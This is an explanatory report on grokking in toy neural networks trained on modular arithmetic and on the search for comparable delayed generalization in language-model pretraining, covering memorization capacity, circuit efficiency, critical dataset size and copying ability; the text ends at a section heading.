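# Discoveries made first in toy models and the search for their counterparts in large models

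## What a toy-first discovery is and what would count as its counterpart

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A computer tunes these numbers on examples until the outputs are right. The best-known large networks are language models, which have billions of parameters and predict the next piece of a text. It is hard to see why such a network does what it does, and experiments on one are expensive. Many researchers therefore study very small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they can inspect every weight and repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

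A toy-first discovery is an effect or mechanism that researchers reported in a small network before anyone had seen it in a large one. Its counterpart is whatever they later find in a large model that matches it. Some widely studied effects were discovered this way, including grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on unseen examples only much later.

### Training, memorizing and generalizing

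In each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula turns the errors into a single number called the training loss, and an algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or a fragment of a word) is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need only small ones. Accuracy, the share of right answers, is a cruder measure than loss because it improves only when the right answer becomes the most probable one.

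A low training loss does not prove that a network has learned anything general, so researchers also test it on held-out data, examples that they kept out of training. A network that does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones has memorized. It is harder to tell whether a network has memorized a single answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text contains the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer. If the model later produces those digits, it may have stored them or it may be able to multiply, and the answer alone does not show which. The paper defines unintended memorization as the information a model holds about a particular dataset, and generalization as the information it holds about the process that generated the data. To measure memorization by itself, Morris and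 colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a toy network can memorize its whole training set, but a language model cannot. A common toy task is addition modulo 59, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 59. The full table has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries, or about 20,000 bits of answers, which some 6,000 parameters could hold. An 8-billion-parameter language model could store about 3.6 gigabytes at the same rate, while Morris and colleagues put the training text of one recent model of that size at around 7 terabytes. The extrapolation is rough, because the capacity estimates come from networks of under 7 million parameters, but the training text is nearly two thousand times larger than the estimated capacity.

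Language models also repeat their training data far less than toy networks, which typically go over the same small table thousands of times. A language model's main training stage, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token over a very large corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix of 6 trillion, followed by stages of only 50 to 100 billion tokens each. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the main stage for the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter model was a single pass over about 4 trillion tokens.

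To study how a model changes during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Few developers publish them, and those who do publish a limited number. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from Pythia, an open family of models, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and every 10,000 steps after that up to 143,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) chose its models partly because their checkpoints are relatively dense, but still samples only about 20 per model over the first trillion tokens. If an effect began and ended between two checkpoints, researchers could not tell when within that interval it happened.

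### Inside a transformer

The large models that matter here are mostly transformers, and so are many of the toy ones. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. After n layers the vector at a given position in the text is

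hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, and Aₖ and Mₖ are the contributions of the attention heads and of the MLP layer in layer k. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can remove one and see what changes in the output.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position it may draw on. The product of query and key is a score, called the attention logit. The head converts its scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.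 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the heads to routers and describes the MLP layers as refining the information the heads bring in. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a mechanism as the organisation of activations and the operations on them that produces a behaviour. A circuit describes a mechanism as a set of components, such as particular attention heads and MLP layers, and the connections along which information flows between them.

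### Toy models and scaled-down models

Research on this subject needs to distinguish two kinds of small model, toy models and scaled-down models. A toy model is trained on a different task from a large model. For example, a network that learns addition modulo 59 is never trained on sentences. Its designers chose the task because they know the rule and can write out every answer. A scaled-down model differs from a large one only in size, and trains on the same kind of data with the same objective.

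Morris and colleagues used both approaches in one paper. They trained toy models on random strings, which let them count the stored bits exactly. They then repeated the measurements on models trained on real text, where the count depends on a larger reference model to estimate what is general. *Tiny language models* (2025) only scales models down. It reports that very small models pretrained on parts of Wikipedia classify text better than untrained counterparts, as large models do.

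The argument for changing the task is that natural text blurs differences between designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a study of network architectures on synthetic pretraining tasks, reports that two designs can score as far apart as 90% and 5% on such tasks, while reasoning examples in ordinary corpora are sparse and mixed with simpler material. It also reports that one architecture did well on knowledge and poorly on reasoning in the synthetic setting, as it does on natural data. This agreement supports using the artificial task for that comparison, but each new comparison has to be checked separately.

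Some work is borderline. Elhage and colleagues studied language models that predict ordinary text but have at most two layers and no MLP layers. They call these toy transformers, though only the architecture is simplified. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) uses "toy" even more loosely, for small, controlled experiments in the further training of full language models.

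Toy-first research starts with the simplest network that shows something interesting, then looks for the same thing in larger models. Elhage and colleagues state this as their plan for finding simple patterns. Their best-known finding was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input, and they said it remained at least partly relevant in much larger models. The approach is appealing partly because it needs modest computing power and little insider knowledge, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. Its weakness is that the discovery may apply only to the toy model. Physicists have long faced this problem, and *Emergence* (2025), a survey across the sciences, treats toy models as showing what is possible, whether or not any real system corresponds to them.

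Research from large to small starts with a large-first discovery, an effect already seen at scale, and reproduces it in small models to explain it. Teams training very large transformers had reported that runs failed at settings that were harmless in small models. In a 22-billion-parameter image model, the attention logits grew so large that the heads put all their weight on single positions. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained small models on web text and produced the same failure by raising the learning rate. The large model's remedy, normalizing queries and keys before the head multiplies them, also worked on the small ones. The researchers extrapolated the trend to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed it. Since the effect was already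 known in large models, the open question was whether the small version was the same effect. The shared symptom and remedy are good evidence that it was.

### Three kinds of counterpart

When researchers say that a toy-first discovery "also happens in large models", they may mean that they found the same effect, that they found the same mechanism, or only that a method developed on the toy model still works there. An effect can be seen in a model's outputs or learning curve, but showing that the mechanism is the same takes evidence about the model's internals. A method, such as a way of locating the components responsible for a behaviour, can work in a large model even if the toy model's findings don't hold there.

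Suppose a researcher trains a tiny network to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its accuracy on held-out strings stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. She switches off attention heads one at a time and finds one that keeps a running count of open brackets. She then studies a large model that writes computer code. Its accuracy at closing brackets also jumps partway through training, so the effect is the same. Switching off heads again identifies the ones responsible, so the method works too. But these heads look back for the most recent unclosed bracket instead of counting, so the mechanism is different. In another large model, she might find the same counting mechanism without the effect, because accuracy rises smoothly during training.

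Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported that small changes in architecture and settings led to qualitatively different algorithms on the same training data. Both of the main algorithms place the numbers on a circle. One then adds the two angles, as on a clock, while the other averages the two points and determines which slice of the circle the average falls in. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews this evidence but still claims that the networks share a single abstract algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithm, from strong universality, in which they also encode it in the same way, and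 judge that the evidence for the weak form is better. For this report, it is enough that anyone who claims a shared mechanism says at which level it is shared.

### Four ways a search can fail

When a search through large models comes back empty, the reason matters as much as the result.

A large model may not show an effect found in a toy model because the conditions for it are absent. One example is double descent, in which error on held-out data falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that it should not appear under the usual measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early, and that this may be why studies of language models at increasing sizes generally do not show it. Such an absence reflects the training recipe more than the size of the model. Wortsman and colleagues met the same problem when they looked for an instability of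 large models in small ones. Their small models trained without trouble at the settings of the large runs, and the instability appeared only when they raised the learning rate. A researcher who suspects that conditions are missing can therefore supply them and look again.

The effect may instead be impossible to measure. Grokking shows up as a gap between training and held-out performance, and web text is so repetitive that it is hard to be sure a held-out passage is new. Sparse checkpoints can also hide when grokking happens. Mechanisms are even harder to detect. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token, that the relevant computation may be spread over many components, and that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss the others. Failing to find a mechanism with these methods is therefore only weak evidence that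 it is absent.

A model may perform the same task by a different mechanism. If Zhong and colleagues had looked only for the clock algorithm, they could have missed how some of their networks add, even though those networks add very well. They might also have mistaken the method those networks use for the clock algorithm. When they isolated single circles in one of the networks that use the slice method, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the outputs, while the correct formula accounted for 99%. A partial match with the expected mechanism is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested a rival.

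A structure can also be present in a network and hardly matter. The same networks contained extra circles that were plainly visible in the vectors for the input numbers. Running the network on each set of circles separately gave 99.7% accuracy for the three main circles and 16.7% for the extra ones, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the extra circles play no significant part in the final predictions. They suspect that these are leftovers that were useful early in training and were then mostly pruned away by weight decay. Looking at the input vectors alone would not have revealed how little the extra circles matter.

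## Grokking in small networks

Grokking was discovered in an experiment small enough to repeat on a single graphics processor. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. The transformers got the missing entries right only long after they had fitted the training entries, when further training seemed pointless.

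### The original experiment

Each table gives the result of one operation for every pair of inputs. In the best-known case the operation was division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number c from 0 to 96 for which c × y and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. Since y cannot be 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 follows 4. It had two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the vectors for the symbols.

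Power and colleagues trained this network on a random half of the division table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which means the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers.

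That run is an extreme case. The researchers trained it without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin, while most of their other runs used strong weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a more typical example, a one-layer transformer trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 113. The network fitted its 3,763 training examples by about step 500, and its held-out loss dropped to near zero between steps 9,000 and 14,000.

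Power and colleagues saw no generalization on some operations within their budget of training steps. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks did not generalize even with 95% of the table in the training set. They concluded that those networks had in effect just memorized the training data.

### Measuring the lag

The generalization lag puts a number on the delay. Let A_train(t) and A_test(t) be the accuracy on training and held-out data after t steps, and choose a threshold τ, such as 99%. Then

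t_train = the first t at which A_train(t) ≥ τ

t_test = the first t at which A_test(t) ≥ τ

lag = t_test − t_train

For the division run the lag is nearly a million steps. For the multiplication run it is roughly 10,000.

Researchers vary the formula, and their choices can change whether a run counts as grokking. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use 99% for training accuracy but 98% for held-out accuracy, because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for many passes over the data and they did not want to count those as grokking. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) requires five evaluations in a row at 99% held-out accuracy, so that a brief spike doesn't count. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, measure when each accuracy comes within 5% of its own maximum, and call a run grokking only if the lag is longer than the time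 the network took to fit its training data. A network that fits its training data after 500 steps and generalizes after 900 has a lag of 400 steps. Song and Ye's formula would count this as delayed generalization because the lag is positive, but Manning-Coe and colleagues would call it steady learning because the lag is shorter than 500 steps.

Most networks are somewhat more accurate on their training examples than on held-out ones, and this gap can last for as long as they are trained. In grokking, held-out accuracy eventually catches up. The networks that memorized x³ + xy² + y had a large gap that did not close within the training budget. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that researchers typically regard a case as more grokking-like when the delay is longer, training accuracy is nearly perfect rather than middling, and held-out accuracy rises more abruptly.

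### How much of the jump comes from the metric

Abruptness is the least reliable of these signs, because accuracy has a threshold built into it. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) works out the consequence for a linear model, which has no hidden layers at all. The model predicts a number, and its prediction counts as correct if the squared error is below some tolerance ε. If L is the average squared error, then for a large sample

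accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. When the loss L is 100 times ε, accuracy is about 8%. It is 25% when L is 10 times ε, 68% when they are equal, and 99.8% when L has fallen to a tenth of ε. So a loss that shrinks at a steady rate produces an accuracy curve that stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. The training loss drops below ε earlier than the held-out loss, and the plot shows a lag followed by a jump, though nothing special happened to the model at the moment of the jump.

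This explanation does not account for the original result. In the division run, the held-out loss kept rising until about step 100,000, long after the network had fitted its training data, and a threshold on accuracy cannot make the loss rise. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) draws the same distinction between "grokking in accuracy" and "grokking in loss", and shows both in a single run on modular arithmetic. Claims of grokking in a new setting should therefore include plots of both loss and accuracy.

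A gradual change in a network's weights can look sudden even in the loss. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 0s and 1s to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were a distraction, but a memorizing network uses all thirty. During training, most of the weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one, and the held-out loss fell sharply only when weight decay had removed the last weights attached to the distracting digits. A longer delay does not always mean a sharper jump. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped curve to training and held-out accuracy, and reports that the jumps appeared to become less sharp as the relative delay grew.

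Generalization can also be delayed in models with nothing like a circuit. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports delayed generalization in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that has no layers. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the updates. If most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary off centre. The weights grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the error takes a very long time to fade, and accuracy itself lags. A lag in a large model would therefore count as the same effect, but it would be weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

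### Two solutions in competition

For the networks that do learn arithmetic, the most developed explanation is that they contain two solutions at once. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe these as a memorizing circuit, which gets only the training examples right, and a generalizing circuit, which gets all examples right.

Their argument starts from what the training procedure minimizes:

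total loss = training loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the weight decay. The training loss never quite reaches zero, so even when every training answer is right, the network can lower the loss further by giving the right answer a higher score, or logit, which it usually does by making its weights larger. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

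Suppose a network contains both circuits, and the generalizing one is more efficient, which Varma and colleagues define as producing the same logits from smaller weights. Shifting weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one then lowers the total loss, even though training accuracy is already perfect. Gradient descent does this gradually, and held-out accuracy rises when the generalizing circuit is strong enough to outweigh the memorizing circuit's wrong answers. This rise is delayed because the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, so the network memorizes first.

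Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking in a simulation without a neural network. They wrote two lookup tables, one for each solution, and let gradient descent adjust only how strongly each contributed to the output. When the general table was efficient but slow-growing, the simulation showed grokking. When they made the general table less efficient than the memorizing one, the held-out loss never fell. When both tables could grow at the same speed, the held-out loss fell together with the training loss.

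This explains why the network switches, but not why the general solution should need smaller weights than the memorizing one. That depends on the amount of training data. Each new example is one more thing to memorize, so a memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A general rule already gives the right answer for the new example and needs no change. At some dataset size the two must need equally large weights, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

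To use invented numbers, suppose that, for a given level of confidence in the answers, memorizing requires 2 units of squared weight per example, while the rule requires 600 units regardless of the number of examples. The crossover is then at 300 examples, above which the rule requires less squared weight.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
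| 100 | 200 | 600 | memorizing |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | neither |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | the rule |

The critical size is 600 / 2 = 300 examples. The argument does not require real penalties to grow in a straight line, only that one rises with the data while the other stays flat. The crossover also does not depend on the strength of the weight decay, α. Because α multiplies both penalties, it cancels, and α × 2 × D = α × 600 gives D = 300 for any α above zero. Stronger weight decay should make a network switch sooner, but should not change which solution it ends up with.

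### Tests of the critical size

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, where there is no rule to find. The weight norm these networks needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples, but it stayed flat for networks that used only the general solution.

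They then tested whether grokking could be reversed by training a network on the full table and continued its training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, memorizing would be more efficient than generalizing, so the network should lose its ability to generalize. Held-out accuracy did fall from near-perfect to near-zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, an effect they named ungrokking. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical, as the cancellation of α implies.

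Close to the critical size, where neither solution has a clear advantage, a network might end up with a mixture. To look for this, the researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly settled at a middling held-out accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others spent millions of steps on such a plateau before generalizing fully. This evidence is thinner, partly because the random starting weights affect how efficient the general circuit is, so the critical size varies from run to run. The researchers also expected that some of the networks still on a plateau would have generalized with more training.

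The account relies on weight decay, but the original million-step run had none, a gap its proponents acknowledge. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself tends slightly toward solutions with small weights, which would act like very weak weight decay and explain why the lag is so long in runs without it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their explanation is strongest for runs with weight decay, where its advance predictions about ungrokking are the best evidence so far for any particular cause of grokking.

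### Data, weight decay and starting weights

Grokking depends on the training settings. Pearce and colleagues, who describe the effect as contingent, trained over a thousand networks with different settings on their task of 0s and 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized the training data. With more, they memorized first and generalized later. With still more, training and held-out loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing.

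The amount of training data also affects how long generalization takes. Power and colleagues measured this on a table showing the result of combining any two rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, but hardly changed the time to fit the training data. If that rate held for five points, the time to generalize would grow five- to eightfold. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out data tended to rise together. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, and with it the network needed less than half as much data to generalize as with most of the others.

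Generalization slows steeply as the dataset shrinks, so an experiment with a fixed number of training steps can miss grokking that would eventually have happened. Varma and colleagues point out that the critical dataset size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. If a network fails to generalize in 100,000 steps, its dataset may be below the critical size, or it may need more training.

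Of the factors that control grokking, the starting weights are the most revealing, because researchers could produce grokking in tasks that do not normally show it by changing them. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) starts from the observation that networks generalize best when the norm of their weights lies in a certain range. Networks below that range cannot fit the data, while above it many solutions fit the training data but fail on other data. A network that starts with overly large weights quickly finds one of these solutions. The training loss is then nearly flat, so only weight decay still moves the weights, slowly shrinking them into that range.

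The length of this wait follows from the arithmetic of shrinking. If the learning rate is η and the weight decay is γ, each step reduces the norm by a fraction ηγ, so the time to shrink from a starting norm w₀ to a good norm w_c is about

t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / (ηγ)

With a learning rate η of 0.001, a network that has to halve its weight norm needs about 700 steps if the weight decay γ is 1, and about 70,000 if γ is 0.01. Liu and colleagues tested this inverse relation on small networks that learned to imitate another network. Across weight decays from 0.03 to 1, the time to fit the training data did not change, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay. They found the same relation for a transformer on modular addition, over about two orders of magnitude.

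The researchers then induced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which small networks normally learn to recognize without any delay. They kept only 1,000 of the images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network fitted its training set quickly, but its accuracy on held-out images improved much later. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, a text classifier fitted its data within about 100 steps and did not start to generalize until about step 1,000, though the improvement was more gradual than on arithmetic. Both cases required unusual initial weights and a small dataset. With the full set of reviews, training and held-out error depended on the weight norm in much the same way, so grokking could not be induced by this method.

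Liu and colleagues also prevented grokking in a setting where it normally occurs. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 while holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, and training and held-out accuracy improved almost together.

Liu and colleagues attribute grokking on arithmetic with ordinary starting weights to how much depends on the representation, meaning the vectors that stand for the inputs. With random vectors for the p numbers, an addition network has to treat each of the roughly p² pairs as a separate case, and it does no better than guessing on pairs it has not seen. With well-arranged vectors, it has only about p cases to learn. The representation matters less for images, because the raw pixels already support good accuracy, and better features only raise it from perhaps 95% towards 100%.

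The size of the weights can control the grokking delay, as Liu and colleagues showed, but a given sequence of weight norms does not by itself make a network generalize. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes an extra training signal, added to the usual loss on modular addition, that groups together some of the inputs. The signal increased the total weight norm two- to threefold. When the researchers forced ordinary training to follow exactly the same sequence of norms without the signal, none of 15 runs generalized.

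### The size of the network

Song and Ye tested whether grokking begins as soon as a network is large enough to memorize its training set. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the modular division table, varying the network size and the modulus p, and ran each combination ten times from different random starting weights. Using the method of Morris and colleagues, they estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the training answers for p = 113 would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters.

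The expectation was wrong. The smallest networks could learn neither the training nor the held-out answers, but networks in a range of larger sizes had ample room to memorize and still generalized with no lag. To see why, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size took to fit a table of random answers with the same information content, and how long they took to generalize on the real table. Small networks memorized so slowly that they learned the division rule first. Both times fell as size increased, but memorization time fell more steeply, so past a certain size networks memorized first and the lag appeared.

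The network size at which the two times are equal predicted well where consistent grokking would begin. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes ranked in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.988), although grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than predicted. The match held when the weight decay, learning rate, share of data used for training and type of arithmetic changed, though the size of the offset shifted. Tests of starting weights and network depth were inconclusive.

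Song and Ye then fitted formulas for the two times on moduli from 97 to 139 and extrapolated them to larger moduli. As p grows, half of the table contains more examples, from 4,656 at p = 97 to 19,701 at p = 199. Memorizing therefore takes longer, and it finishes first over a narrower range of network sizes. They predicted that this range would vanish at about p = 168, with an uncertainty interval from 149 to 193. When they trained networks on larger moduli, the grokking region did thin out. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no network size they sampled showed a lag in all ten seeds. The five exceptions above the predicted limit were at p = 173, 181 and 191.

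The criterion is strict, since a size at which nine of ten seeds lagged would not count as grokking consistently. The result also covers only one family of networks on one kind of task, and the formulas need new calibration for each training setup. Still, with the share of the table fixed and the network's size free to vary, consistent grokking disappeared as the amount of data grew, which runs against the idea that networks grok more as everything scales up.

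This fits with the critical dataset size if grokking occurs only within a band of dataset sizes. Below the band, memorizing is more efficient than learning the rule, so the network never generalizes. Above it, memorizing takes longer than learning the rule, so the network generalizes at once. Within the band, the network memorizes first and then switches to the rule because the rule is more efficient. The lower edge comes from Varma and colleagues and the upper one from Song and Ye. Neither paper measured both edges in the same networks, so the band is an inference from the two.

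### Grokked and steadily trained networks

If grokking left a distinctive mark on the finished network, researchers could look for it in large models without following their training. To test whether it does, Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and data, and multiplied the initial weights by a larger or smaller number to get either grokking or steady learning.

On addition modulo 113, grokked and steadily trained networks learned the same features, the waves that make up the circuit for modular addition. A score of how cleanly each neuron specializes in a single frequency averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones. The expected score for a neuron devoted to one frequency is about 0.5. The second task was to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins, from a physics model of magnetism, as ordered or disordered. Neurons in both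 kinds of network tracked the energy of the grid.

The networks differed in how compactly they stored what they had learned. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this by deleting the smallest weights and measuring accuracy. With suitable settings, a steadily trained addition network lost 95% of its weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, and the best compression was about five times what grokking achieved. This advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200 examples, and it did not appear in the magnetism task.

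The task also affected what happened during the delay. In the addition networks, the features kept sharpening while accuracy stayed flat, but in the magnetism networks, nothing measurable developed until accuracy jumped. Researchers therefore need the training history to tell whether grokking took place, because neither inspecting the finished network nor searching for hidden progress can reliably show it. For large models, that means saving frequent checkpoints.

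### What these conditions predict for one pass over a huge corpus

Language-model pretraining differs from these experiments in almost every condition that matters, and even the definition of the lag is hard to apply. The lag is measured by comparing accuracy on training examples with accuracy on new ones, but in a single pass through the data, every batch is new when the model first sees it. Apart from duplicated text, the training loss that developers record is therefore a held-out measurement, so the training and held-out curves cannot separate. By contrast, if the original division run used the usual batch of 512 examples, it went through its 4,656 training examples more than 100,000 times in a million steps.

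The corpus is also far too large to memorize. By Morris and colleagues' figures, it is nearly two thousand times the model's capacity. Even if the text could be compressed tenfold, the ratio would be around 200, while Song and Ye's networks memorized datasets that filled between 2% and 51% of their estimated capacity. A model that cannot fit the whole training set cannot reach perfect training accuracy early and generalize later. Taken as one dataset, the corpus therefore lies far above the band, and training and held-out loss should fall together.

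The prediction is weaker for particular tasks within the corpus, because the number of examples of each rule varies enormously. If a rule appears in a few thousand distinct examples, with copies scattered through the text, a model could memorize them first and learn the rule later, as a toy network does. If a rule appears in only a handful of examples, however often they are repeated, memorizing them may always be more efficient than learning the rule. If the rule appears in new examples each time, memorizing old ones does not reduce the loss on the next one, so there should be no such lag.

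Even if a large model generalized late on some tasks, the overall loss might not show it. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic model to contain many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, but their explanation of the sharp transition in arithmetic assumes there are no circuits between a fast memorizing one and a slow general one. They also note that efficiency is harder to define when no circuit fits the training data perfectly. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest models may grok many things at different speeds. Summed over thousands of tasks, these delays would produce a smooth loss curve, so a search for grokking has to track individual tasks. The best place to look is any stage of training in which a model goes over a small dataset many times.

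## The search for grokking in language-model training

Researchers who looked for grokking in language models first had to decide what would count as grokking. Pretraining has no fixed set of training examples to compare with held-out examples of the same task, so the researchers in each study chose their own substitutes, and much of what they found depends on those choices.

### Why the original definition does not carry over

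*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) lists several difficulties in looking for grokking in language models. The models are trained to predict the next token, but researchers are interested in abilities such as solving maths problems or writing working programs. Loss on text and accuracy on problems measure different things, so a gap between them is not a gap between training and held-out performance. The corpus also mixes many kinds of text, which become predictable at different times. And because a model sees most passages only once, its loss on a passage can settle before it has trained on that passage. Li, Fan and Zhou still call such a passage memorized, but concede that earlier work might have called this generalization.

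Steady learning can also look like grokking when one curve shows the loss on all text and the other shows performance on a single skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The overall loss falls by only 0.002, which is too little to see on a plot. The model seems to acquire the skill long after it has stopped learning, although it memorized nothing and may have been acquiring other skills the whole time. A convincing case of grokking in pretraining has to rule out this simpler explanation.

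### Copying from the prompt

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied a model's ability to copy from its prompt. They trained a transformer with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of a public text corpus and saved checkpoints at regular intervals. Their test prompt contains 50 sequences of random tokens, each about 18 tokens long, followed by a repeat of the first 12 tokens of one sequence. The model is right if it continues with the last six tokens of that sequence. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have learned the answer during training and has to find it in the prompt.

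The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues saw this as a form of grokking. When they halved or doubled the batch size, copying still appeared after about 38,000 steps, so its timing depended on the number of updates rather than the number of tokens. They compared this with a report that dataset size does not affect the speed of grokking. They also found that induction heads, which do the copying, formed in shallow layers first and deeper layers later, and noted that other researchers had observed the same order in grokked networks.

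The objection about mismatched quantities applies to the lag, because loss on web text and accuracy on random strings measure different tasks. Lv and colleagues concede that training loss does not fully capture the kind of saturation seen in traditional grokking experiments, so they also measured how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, a common sign that it is using the context. This score settled after about 4,000 steps, long before copying accuracy stopped improving.

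That comparison is fairer because both measures concern the use of context, but it does not show memorization either. A model that predicts late tokens better by looking back at earlier ones is already applying a general rule. The ability to apply the rule to strings unlike any normal text came later, whereas a toy network that groks starts by memorizing.

The scoring may also exaggerate the jump, because the model has to get all six tokens right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it completes the sequence about 12% of the time. This rises to 53% at 0.9 and 89% at 0.98. A gradual improvement on single tokens would therefore produce a steep rise in the reported accuracy. A plot of the loss on the copied tokens would show whether the underlying change was also sudden.

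The batch-size result is hard to interpret as a parallel to grokking. In single-pass training, changing the batch size changes how many new examples each update averages over, not the size of a fixed dataset like the one a toy network trains on. A skill that needs a certain number of updates would produce the same result whether or not the model had memorized anything first.

The experiments on regularization, or measures against overfitting, give the idea of grokking more support. When Lv and colleagues dropped a random 10% of the model's attention weights during training, the jump came after 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, although accuracy fluctuated more. Weight decay raised the final accuracy. Both results match what happens in toy networks, but regularization also helps ordinary learning. The study therefore shows that copying arrives late and responds to some of the same settings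 as grokking, but not that the same process causes the delay.

### Benchmark scores in a 7-billion-parameter model

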